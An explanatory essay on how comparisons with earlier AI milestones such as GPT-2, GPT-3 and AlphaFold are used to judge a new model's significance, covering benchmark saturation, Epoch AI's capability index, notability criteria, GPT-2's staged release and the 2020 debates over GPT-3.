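# How earlier AI milestones are used to judge whether a new model is significant

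## What a comparison with an earlier milestone claims

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write software or do other work. OpenAI, an American company, makes the best-known series, which includes GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). AlphaFold 2, which Google's laboratory DeepMind presented in 2020, is a different kind of AI model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

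When a new model comes out, people compare it with earlier systems. They may say that it is as large a step as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, that its makers are withholding it the way OpenAI withheld GPT-2, or that chemistry is about to have its AlphaFold moment. The earlier system in such a comparison is the reference milestone. The baseline is the model or trend from which an advance is measured, and it may be different from the reference milestone. For example, someone who calls GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4 is using GPT-4 as the reference milestone, but the comparison has two baselines, because the step to GPT-4 is measured from GPT-3 and the step to GPT-5 is measured from GPT-4.

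People are now quick to call a new model a milestone. In September 2026, a columnist for Mint watched acquaintances greet Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as if it were a moon landing, then call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a watershed two days later. On whether that week was the most decisive in the history of AI, the columnist's short answer was that it was too soon to tell. That is right for some meanings of the question and wrong for others, because some of what people mean by such praise can be measured on the day a model is released.

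### Size, reception and consequence

A comparison of size compares one capability jump with another, where a capability jump is the measured difference in performance between a model and its baseline. Before GPT-5 came out, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relayed a report that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a writer with no technical background recalled expecting the new model to feel like as big a jump as the earlier one.

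Checking such a claim requires measuring all three models on the same scale. The usual scales are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and they leave less room to show improvement as scores rise. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming exercises, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 scored 67 percent and GPT-5 scored 93.4 percent. Because the maximum is 100 percent, GPT-5 could not have gained more than 33 points over GPT-4 however good it was, a limit researchers call saturation.

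Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, worked around the problem by comparing each generation's gains on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time. It also cited a measure that covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times that of GPT-3 (about 5.2 doublings), and GPT-5's was 25 times that of GPT-4 (about 4.6 doublings). Epoch judged both steps consistent with the longer trend. The claim that GPT-5's step was "much smaller" is hard to sustain on that measure, though a different measure might support it.

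A claim about the size of an improvement is easier to check when it names the baseline. In the technical document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) claimed a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can look up both models' scores, and can also object that the company chose the baseline.

A comparison of reception is about what people did in response to a model. Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public in April 2026, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* observed that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2. Readers can quickly check this claim about two companies' decisions, but it gives almost no information about how capable either model was. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* drew the same parallel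 but noted a difference in evidence: OpenAI had worried about convincing fake news, whereas Mythos had already found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The risk with this kind of comparison is that readers apply their view of the earlier case to the new one. Someone who remembers the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt will be inclined to see the Mythos decision as another, even though the similarity alone is no reason to think so.

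Comparing a new model's consequences with those of an earlier milestone means predicting what the model will change. John Jumper, who leads DeepMind's protein work, told Fortune (2025) that AlphaFold's impact had exceeded all expectations. By then he had shared a Nobel Prize for it, and many graduate biology students were learning to use it as a standard tool. An "AlphaFold moment" in another science would have to change daily practice in a similar way, and whether it can depends on the science as well as the model.

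*The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* argues that materials science lacks two conditions that helped AlphaFold succeed. An amino acid sequence is basically enough to determine a protein's structure under the conditions biologists care about, but a material's composition does not determine its structure, because disorder, surfaces and the order of the manufacturing steps also matter. Biologists also had the Protein Data Bank, a large public store of measured structures, while materials scientists have nothing comparable. The post's author, who disclaims expertise and wrote after attending one small conference, would not be surprised if the moment took decades. He also recalls that DeepMind's 2023 GNoME paper claimed hundreds of thousands of new materials and that, to his knowledge, none had since emerged. His forecast and recollection are weak evidence, but the argument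 about structure and data does not depend on his authority.

A new model sometimes shares important conditions with the earlier milestone. When DeepMind's drug-discovery offshoot Isomorphic Labs announced a new model in 2026, Scientific American ran the headline *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, presenting it as a successor to AlphaFold. The model's task, predicting how proteins interact with possible drugs, is close to AlphaFold's. But Isomorphic is keeping the model to itself, so it cannot spread through university laboratories as AlphaFold 2 did.

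### Four senses of "significant"

People who make these comparisons use "significant" in at least four ways. They may mean that the model performs better than the earlier trend predicts, that it surprised forecasters, that very many people use it, or that later developments depended on it.

A result can follow the trend and still be surprising. A trend is a line through past results, and forecasters may not expect it to continue. If progress is fast and most of them expect it to slow, a model that lands exactly on the line will surprise them. A significant advance can also be unsurprising. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that many of his colleagues thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected", though he did not deny that it was a significant advance. Evidence of surprise has to date from before the result, because hindsight bias leads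 people to remember an outcome as more predictable than it seemed beforehand.

Suppose a developer builds a hypothetical model, Alder, into a free messaging app, and 200 million people use it within two months. Its benchmark scores fall on the trend line, and a panel of forecasters had predicted them almost exactly. Three years later, a successor has replaced it, no other developer has borrowed from its design, and historians of the field don't mention it. Alder was significant only in how widely it was used. A newspaper that called it "the biggest AI release of the year" would have been right about the number of users but would have misled readers who thought the phrase referred to capability.

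GPT-5 was close to a real case. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford judged the model's advance on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, to be in line with the trend, and noted that it failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. He still called the release "a giant leap for normal people".

A company can also judge a new model by how useful it is to that company. Shagun Ohri, who runs an AI company, told Mint that her firm asks which capability became materially better and whether that improves the firm's own work. The result of this test can differ from one company to another.

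### From benchmark scores to months of trend

Judging whether a model beats the trend requires a scale that does not saturate every two years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. These definitions depend on each other, but a statistical fit can solve for both capability and difficulty at once, provided that enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. Examiners use the same technique, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

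Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 and 72 percent. The same ten-point gain in ECI therefore adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, which is a good reason not to judge the size of an advance from a single test.

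The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two, so an ECI of 156 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

This makes it possible to express a capability jump in time:

months of trend = points gained ÷ points per year × 12.

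Suppose Alder's predecessor scored 150, Alder scores 156, and the best models have been gaining 12 points a year. At that rate, a 6-point gain takes six months. If the predecessor came out six months before Alder, Alder is on schedule. If it came out only two months before, Alder is four months ahead, and one may start to ask whether this is a trend break, meaning a capability jump clearly larger than the earlier rate of progress predicts for the time elapsed.

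How large a lead must be to count as clear depends partly on measurement error. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, a score of 161.6, with a 90 percent interval from 158.9 to 164.7. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval spans about five months of progress. A lead of a month or two is therefore weak evidence that a model is actually ahead.

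The choice of trend matters at least as much. Epoch's figure of 14 points a year starts with the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. For models without that ability, Epoch finds 6 points a year. A gain of seven points is six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one. A single release also can't show whether the rate itself has changed, because a high score could be an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method as a way to detect rapid accelerations in capability, but that requires scores from later models as well.

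Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates models that developers have tuned to particular benchmarks. Highly specialised models may also score low despite being excellent at their speciality. AlphaFold 2, for example, could not take most of the tests because it cannot process written questions. The data behind Epoch's trend estimate start in February 2023, too late to include GPT-2 or GPT-3, so comparing a new model with those milestones requires another scale.

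### Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model

Trend is only one of the four senses, and Epoch has also tried to write down a broader standard. Its database held 3,545 models in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists the criteria for marking a model as notable, any one of which is enough. The right-hand column below sorts these criteria by date, based on the evidence each requires. Epoch does not sort them this way.

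| Criterion | Threshold | When an observer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark | Release day, from the developer's scores; independent tests take longer |
| Training cost | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater | Release day, if the developer discloses enough for an estimate |
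| Use | Over one million monthly active users | Weeks or months later |
| Citations | Over 5,000 | Usually years later |
| Historical significance | A significant advance in AI history, even without the best performance | Years or decades later |
| Staff discretion | As notable as the models above | At any time |

The release-day criteria are easy to meet. A model that beats the previous best even slightly is state of the art, even if the trend predicted a larger gain, and none of the criteria depends on how surprising the result is. The benchmark must be established, for example by having 100 citations or ten submissions from at least three research groups. A new kind of ability may therefore have no qualifying benchmark at first, although Epoch's staff can accept other convincing evidence.

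Evidence that takes years to accumulate, such as citations, comes closer to what people usually mean by a milestone. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers citing AlphaFold, but AlphaFold 2 had none when it was released. Epoch AI notes that many breakthroughs in neural networks performed worse than rival techniques when they appeared and mattered through the work they influenced. The criterion of historical significance exists because of such breakthroughs, which a benchmark table would have ranked poorly at release.

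The threshold for inclusion is also a choice. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* required 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion, and a description of the dataset on Epoch AI's website still gives the lower figure. A paper with 3,000 citations meets that threshold but would have to qualify on another criterion under the higher one.

The database also has far fewer early models, with 215 from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. For the early period, Epoch concentrated on notable models that textbooks and reviews mention, so the early entries are mostly models that later writers found important. This is a selection effect, which distorts comparisons because people remember and use only the milestones that proved important.

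## GPT-2 (2019): a model withheld because of possible misuse

Commentators who compared Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-2 in 2026 were thinking of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. In 2019 people argued about both that decision and how capable the model was, and someone could be right about one and wrong about the other.

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as OpenAI's first GPT model. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from the web. Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019) collected about 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

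The GPT-2 team reasoned that web text already contains examples of many tasks. An article may quote a French sentence and then give the English, so a model that can translate will predict the English words better. The team therefore tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, which researchers call zero-shot testing. To get a summary, for example, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, because people online write that before a summary. Without this hint, the average score fell by 6.4 points.

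### What the paper measured

GPT-2 was best at predicting text, which is what OpenAI had trained it to do. It beat the previous records on seven of eight datasets, although it had not trained on any of them. The usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 reduced the record perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. A perplexity of 8.6 corresponds to choosing among 8.6 equally likely words.

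GPT-2's improvement in accuracy on LAMBADA can look large or small depending on the comparison. It got the last word right 52.66 percent of the time, about 34 points above an earlier language model's 19 percent. With a filter that excluded very common words, GPT-2 scored 63.24 percent, about 4 points above the best earlier system of any kind, which had reached 59.23 percent.

GPT-2 did much worse on most of the tasks people might want a model to do. The scores in the first four rows below measure, out of 100, how closely its answers match reference answers.

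| Task, without specific training | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | 89 for humans, with the best trained system close behind |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random; 32.8 for the best system |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Translating English into French | 5 | Slightly higher for replacing each word from a bilingual word list |
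| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

The score of 55 was still impressive because it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. But Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often took shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. The French results surprised them because they had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. They also checked whether the test questions had appeared in the training data, and found that overlap gave GPT-2 only a small advantage. They concluded that, without further training, GPT-2 was "still far from use-able" in practice.

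Most people formed their impression of GPT-2 from its writing, especially a fake news story about the discovery of unicorns. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it had chosen the samples by hand. It reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin pointed out that the unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, which a reader who skims can easily miss.

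### The release, from February to November

OpenAI published the paper and the smallest version of the model on 14 February 2019. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and the announcement |
| May | 355 million | A collection of GPT-2's outputs, for research on detecting them |
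| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detection program |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), published in August and updated in November, is the main record of what OpenAI learned. It describes the February decision as the first step of a "staged release". In the original announcement, OpenAI had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and it introduced the staged plan in May. Most of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, so the company was largely assessing its own decision, although researchers at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute contributed their own studies.

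The Cornell researchers tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better stories beforehand, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest as a reason to release the full model. Some participants noticed mistakes in a story but still rated it credible because the plot seemed plausible.

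OpenAI's detection program identified text from the full model about 95 percent of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose people write 99 of every 100 posts on a website and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of both human and machine text. It will flag about five human posts for every machine-written one.

Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November.

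### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses. It did not call the model "too dangerous" in its announcement. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the implications.

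The headlines were less careful. A blog post from the next day, pbokelly's *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019), reproduces a *Guardian* headline with the words "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". In November, The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) dropped the "may be" and described the system as one OpenAI had said was too dangerous to share. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a headline of this kind "overwrought", even though she found GPT-2's text astoundingly humanlike.

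The Next Web put part of the blame on OpenAI, which had sent selected journalists an advance email, half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models. According to the same article, OpenAI later explained that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had not been completely sure that it wasn't. Its representatives added that they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

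The headline phrase is a recognisable summary of the decision, but it presents a worry about what might happen as a finding about one model. The difference affects later judgements, because a harmless release would have refuted a claim by OpenAI that GPT-2 would cause serious harm, but a claim that harm was possible is much harder to refute.

### Reactions in February 2019

Many academic researchers in language processing thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype, a view Jeremy Howard summarized the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). Zachary Lipton mocked the "puffy press release" in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019).

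On 19 February the researcher Matt Gardner complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model before its announcement while no researchers he knew of had. He concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. The same day Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. The Next Web collected these posts along with one from 15 February, in which Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, wrote that the aim was to start a conversation about how to assess such risks.

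Howard disagreed with his colleagues about the model. He accepted that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of its predecessor, but he thought OpenAI had shown something "fundamentally qualitatively different", and every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He also estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. The first GPT had taken 8 graphics processors a month to train, so a model ten times the size would need 80 for a month, or about $50,000 in rented computing. He doubled this to allow for trial and error, and expected a copy to take at least a couple of months.

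GPT-2 was harder to replicate than some people said, but OpenAI could not keep the method to itself. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size with at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. He reported in *Addendum* that its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109.47, much worse than GPT-2's 8.63, and he suspected that it wrote worse text than OpenAI's smallest version. He decided not to release it. By August, however, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done.

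Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed GPT-2's abilities on 18 February 2019 in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* The next day he published an essay arguing that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence. He believed that intelligence consists of prediction, so a system that learns other skills by getting better at prediction is making progress towards general intelligence. When a machine learning researcher objected that GPT-2 was only a statistical pattern matcher, Alexander replied that the same was true of people. He did not think GPT-2 was close to human ability. He compared the best AI of 2019 to "a brain running at 5% capacity", as quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence*.

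### Was OpenAI wrong about harm?

Howard was also sure that people would use GPT-2 maliciously. OpenAI looked for signs of this by monitoring online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone was writing the code to do it. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. The team believed that media attention had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May.

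GPT-2 could produce harmful text, even though no misuse was observed. The Middlebury researchers further trained copies of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies' output was consistent enough to serve as propaganda.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding covers a period in which OpenAI had not released the full model to the public, which limits its use as evidence that the caution was mistaken. Most of the evidence concerns the smaller versions, and the 774-million-parameter one had been available for less than three months. The monitoring could also miss some misuse. Solaiman and colleagues thought that governments and sophisticated criminals were the most likely to have the means to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe.

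OpenAI would have found little misuse of GPT-2 whether withholding the model had prevented misuse or nobody had wanted to misuse it. To tell which was true, one would need to know what happened after a similar model became freely available, but the November report came only about three months after the Brown students' release.

Even if GPT-2's release caused no harm, that would not show whether the decision to delay it was reasonable. If OpenAI had thought there was a 5 percent chance of serious misuse, it would have expected none, but might still have considered a nine-month delay worthwhile to reduce the risk.

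There is better evidence that OpenAI overestimated one part of the danger. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled and less well-funded people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". This directly corrects the company's earlier judgement, and it doesn't depend on knowing what governments were doing in secret.

Howard had raised a different objection in February, which did not depend on whether anyone misused GPT-2. He thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000 to build its own model. Withholding GPT-2 would not stop such an attacker, but it would keep the model from small organisations that might use it to develop defences. He also saw a benefit in giving people time to prepare, and said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

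The delay did gain some time, roughly six months, before the Brown students published their model. During that period other groups studied how to detect machine-written text, and some of them also held back their largest models. OpenAI's decision may not explain all of this, since researchers might have done much of the same work if the full model had been public.

### Was GPT-2 a significant advance in capability?

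The critics were right that GPT-2 contained no major new algorithm. The Next Web suggested that an accurate headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". But they missed the important result, which was the effect of size. Radford and colleagues had trained four versions that differed mainly in size and tested each on the same tasks.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Children's Book Test, common nouns |
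|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99% | 35.13 | 87.65% |
| 345 million | 55.48% | 15.60 | 92.35% |
| 762 million | 60.12% | 10.87 | 93.45% |
| 1,542 million | 63.24% | 8.63 | 93.30% |

(OpenAI later gave slightly higher parameter counts for the three smaller versions.)

Radford and colleagues described the improvement across tasks as log-linear, meaning each doubling in model size adds about the same amount to the score. They also found that even the largest version had not learned all it could from its training text. In the announcement, OpenAI predicted that more computing power and data would improve performance further, which could be tested with later models.

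In February 2019, the evidence that larger models would keep improving was suggestive but limited. On LAMBADA, the gain in accuracy per doubling in size fell from about 6 points between the two smallest versions of GPT-2 to about 3 between the two largest. On the Children's Book Test, where the model fills in a missing word, the largest version did no better than the one half its size. A cautious reader could have concluded from these results that larger models would soon stop improving much. The results on factual questions were more encouraging. The largest version answered only 4.1 percent correctly, but that was 5.3 times as many as the smallest version.

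Later models supported the optimists. Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and in May 2020 OpenAI followed GPT-2 with GPT-3, which Gwern's essay *Scaling hypothesis* describes as 117 times larger and far more powerful at generating text. People who had dismissed GPT-2 as merely a bigger model were right about what it was but wrong to conclude that it was insignificant. This was a false negative, regardless of whether anyone misused the model.

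It is harder to say how much of the later progress depended on GPT-2. OpenAI noted in February 2019 that others had already published similar hypotheses about computing power and data, and the paper cites a 2017 study of how performance changes with model size and the amount of training data. Another laboratory might have reached the same result somewhat later. Howard answered that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that something can be done, and GPT-2 had shown it to many people who had never read the earlier studies.

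## GPT-3 (2020): one paper read as disappointing and as decisive

OpenAI announced GPT-2 fifteen months before it published its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), in late May 2020. The new model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but almost the same design. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists one difference, in the pattern of attention, the mechanism that transformer networks like these use to relate each word to the words before it. The GPT-3 paper describes the rest of the method as a fairly simple enlargement of GPT-2's, with a bigger model, more text and longer training.

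The 117-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 overstates GPT-3's lead over other models. Other groups had built models larger than GPT-2 in the meantime, and GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest, Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. The increase looked smaller to people who had followed those models than to people who remembered only GPT-2.

### Few-shot learning

In 2020 researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of examples of the task, which changes its parameters. The GPT-3 team instead left the parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. In zero-shot tests the prompt contained only an instruction. One-shot tests added one example, and few-shot tests usually added 10 to 100.

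One of the tests used words whose last letters someone had moved to the front. A short prompt for it could look like this:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
ngmorni = morning
dengar =
```

One test gave GPT-3 words whose letters had been rotated, such as "dengar", and asked for the original word, "garden". GPT-3 solved 3.7 percent of these puzzles with only an instruction, 21.7 percent with one example, and 37.9 percent with a hundred. Such scrambled words are probably rare on the web, so Brown and colleagues thought the model was learning the task from the prompt, though they could not be certain. For few-shot results in general, they left open whether a model learns something new or only recognises a task from its training.

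### Ahead of some specialised systems, far behind others

The table gives GPT-3's few-shot scores out of 100, next to the best earlier result that Brown and colleagues found.

| Task | GPT-3 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Questions about a passage, in conversation (CoQA) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
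| Eight varied language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| High-school English exams (RACE) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

Random guessing would score 50 on WiC. On trivia questions, GPT-3 answered without retrieving any documents and beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million of them.

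The capability jump looks much larger with GPT-2 as the baseline. GPT-2 scored 55 on the conversational questions, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples. On French-to-English translation, GPT-2 scored 11.5, while GPT-3 scored 21.2 without examples and 39.2 with 64. Size does not explain all of the translation gain, because OpenAI had filtered foreign-language pages out of GPT-2's training text but kept them in GPT-3's.

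Brown and colleagues also asked people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones. The participants were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 76 percent for articles written by the smallest of the team's eight models.

OpenAI meant to remove the test questions from the training data, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. The team estimated that the leftover questions made little difference on most tests, and it marked the doubtful scores.

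### Two readings from 2020

nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had built a bot on GPT-2, wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* immediately after the release. He called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In his view GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance because it showed what much larger transformers could do when people did not know it. By 2020 everyone knew, so showing it again with a bigger number added little.

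The benchmark results did not impress him either. GPT-3 did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, which researchers had created because transformers had made the previous test too easy. He also saw little sign in the SuperGLUE graph that GPT-3 was learning from the examples in its prompt, since the score rose with the first example and then stayed almost flat. Brown and colleagues described the same graph as showing steady improvement.

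Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thought the paper was one of the most important in the field. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he admitted that he had expected the gains from size to shrink by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size, and the gains had not shrunk. It had also learned to pick up tasks from examples, although nobody had designed it to. He took these results as support for the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a suitable network will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour if developers simply keep enlarging it and its training data.

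Gwern argues that a model trained to predict text first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. The mistakes that remain are harder ones, such as writing that ice cream in a freezer will melt, and the model needs something like common sense and reasoning to avoid them. He had long considered this argument logical but unconvincing, because the model might need impossibly large amounts of data and computing power. GPT-3 persuaded him that these amounts were attainable.

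The two writers disagreed less about the model than their titles suggest. Both thought the standard benchmarks did not capture what was interesting about it. Gwern was impressed by its jokes and its mostly working JavaScript tutorials. nostalgebraist was struck by an experiment in which GPT-3 read the definition of an invented noun, "farduddle", and used it correctly in a sentence. He could not understand why OpenAI had reported a handful of such successes without running a proper test. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), he explained that he had meant the paper was disappointing, not the model. On most tasks, GPT-3 given a few examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. He concluded that prompting was a poor way to find out what GPT-3 could do.

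Their real disagreement was about what would happen next, and both made predictions that later events can test.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, 2020: people will always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompts | Wrong for most users, who now write prompts, though developers fine-tune the models first |
| nostalgebraist, 2020: more size is unlikely to close the few-shot gap on tasks such as WiC | Doubtful for WiC, where a user closed half of the gap by rewording the prompt, without a larger model |
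| nost, 2021: larger models will automate routine language tasks | Largely right |
| nost, 2021: little will come of larger models' abstract reasoning | Hard to square with later results in mathematics, though developers had added new training methods by then |
| Gwern, 2020: models with trillions of parameters will be feasible and useful | Gains continued, but by 2022 he expected parameter counts to stall because developers had trained existing models on too little text |
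| Gwern, 2020: WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, will fall by 10 trillion parameters | Difficult to check, because developers often keep model sizes secret |
| Gwern, 2020: GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | Wrong; by May 2022 several organisations had built their own versions |

nostalgebraist's claim that few-shot learning would not be part of a future general intelligence is missing from the table because it can't be checked without an agreed definition of general intelligence. Gwern has edited his essay since 2020, so some of its wording may be later than its date. nostalgebraist's post of 2021 quotes several of the central passages, which shows that those at least existed by then.

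### The summer of 2020

OpenAI gave invited developers access to GPT-3 that summer, and their demonstrations spread quickly. In July Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much", even though he had a commercial interest in it. He called the model impressive but said it still had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of this approach to AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in August that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They had given it the openings of short stories that took common sense to continue. In one, a person accidentally adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

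nostalgebraist, despite his disappointment with the paper, defended GPT-3 against critics who marked its stories in this way. He thought that some of the continuations they had failed were perfectly good fiction. A language model continues a text as some writer might, and a writer may well want the juice to be poisoned. Such a failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. A sensible answer to one story would not have shown much either, and the critics were right that a user who needs reliable answers is no better off for knowing that a wrong one would make a good story.

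### An accusation of hindsight bias

In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, a reader called dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted before the paper came out, based on his experience, about a 175-billion-parameter model. If he had no clear prediction, dxu wrote, his review could be nothing but hindsight bias.

nostalgebraist replied that he had drawn on his experience to judge whether GPT-3's abilities were useful, which was a separate question from whether he had foreseen them. He answered the question anyway. He would have predicted better scores, by extrapolating from the models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he would have predicted that fine-tuned models would stay well ahead. dxu called the first prediction trivial, because it only said that existing trends would continue to some unknown degree.

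The accusation was partly fair, because nostalgebraist was reconstructing his expectations after reading the results, and experiments on hindsight have found that memory is least reliable then. But the same doubt applies to people who said that GPT-3 had changed their minds. One commenter estimated that his confidence in scaling language models had risen from 60 to 90 percent, and he too was recalling the first figure afterwards. Also, nostalgebraist's argument that GPT-3 was not very useful does not depend on whether he had foreseen its scores.

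Researchers had recorded conflicting expectations before GPT-3 was released. Earlier in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published a formula for how a language model's prediction error falls with size, data and computing power, and GPT-3 followed the trend closely. But other researchers, whom Brown and colleagues quote, had noted the same year that doubling the size of the best model had recently added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and concluded that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then gained 8 points on that test without examples and 18 with them. It was about 3.4 doublings larger than Turing-NLG, so it gained roughly 2.4 or 5.5 points per doubling, and the returns on the test had not diminished.

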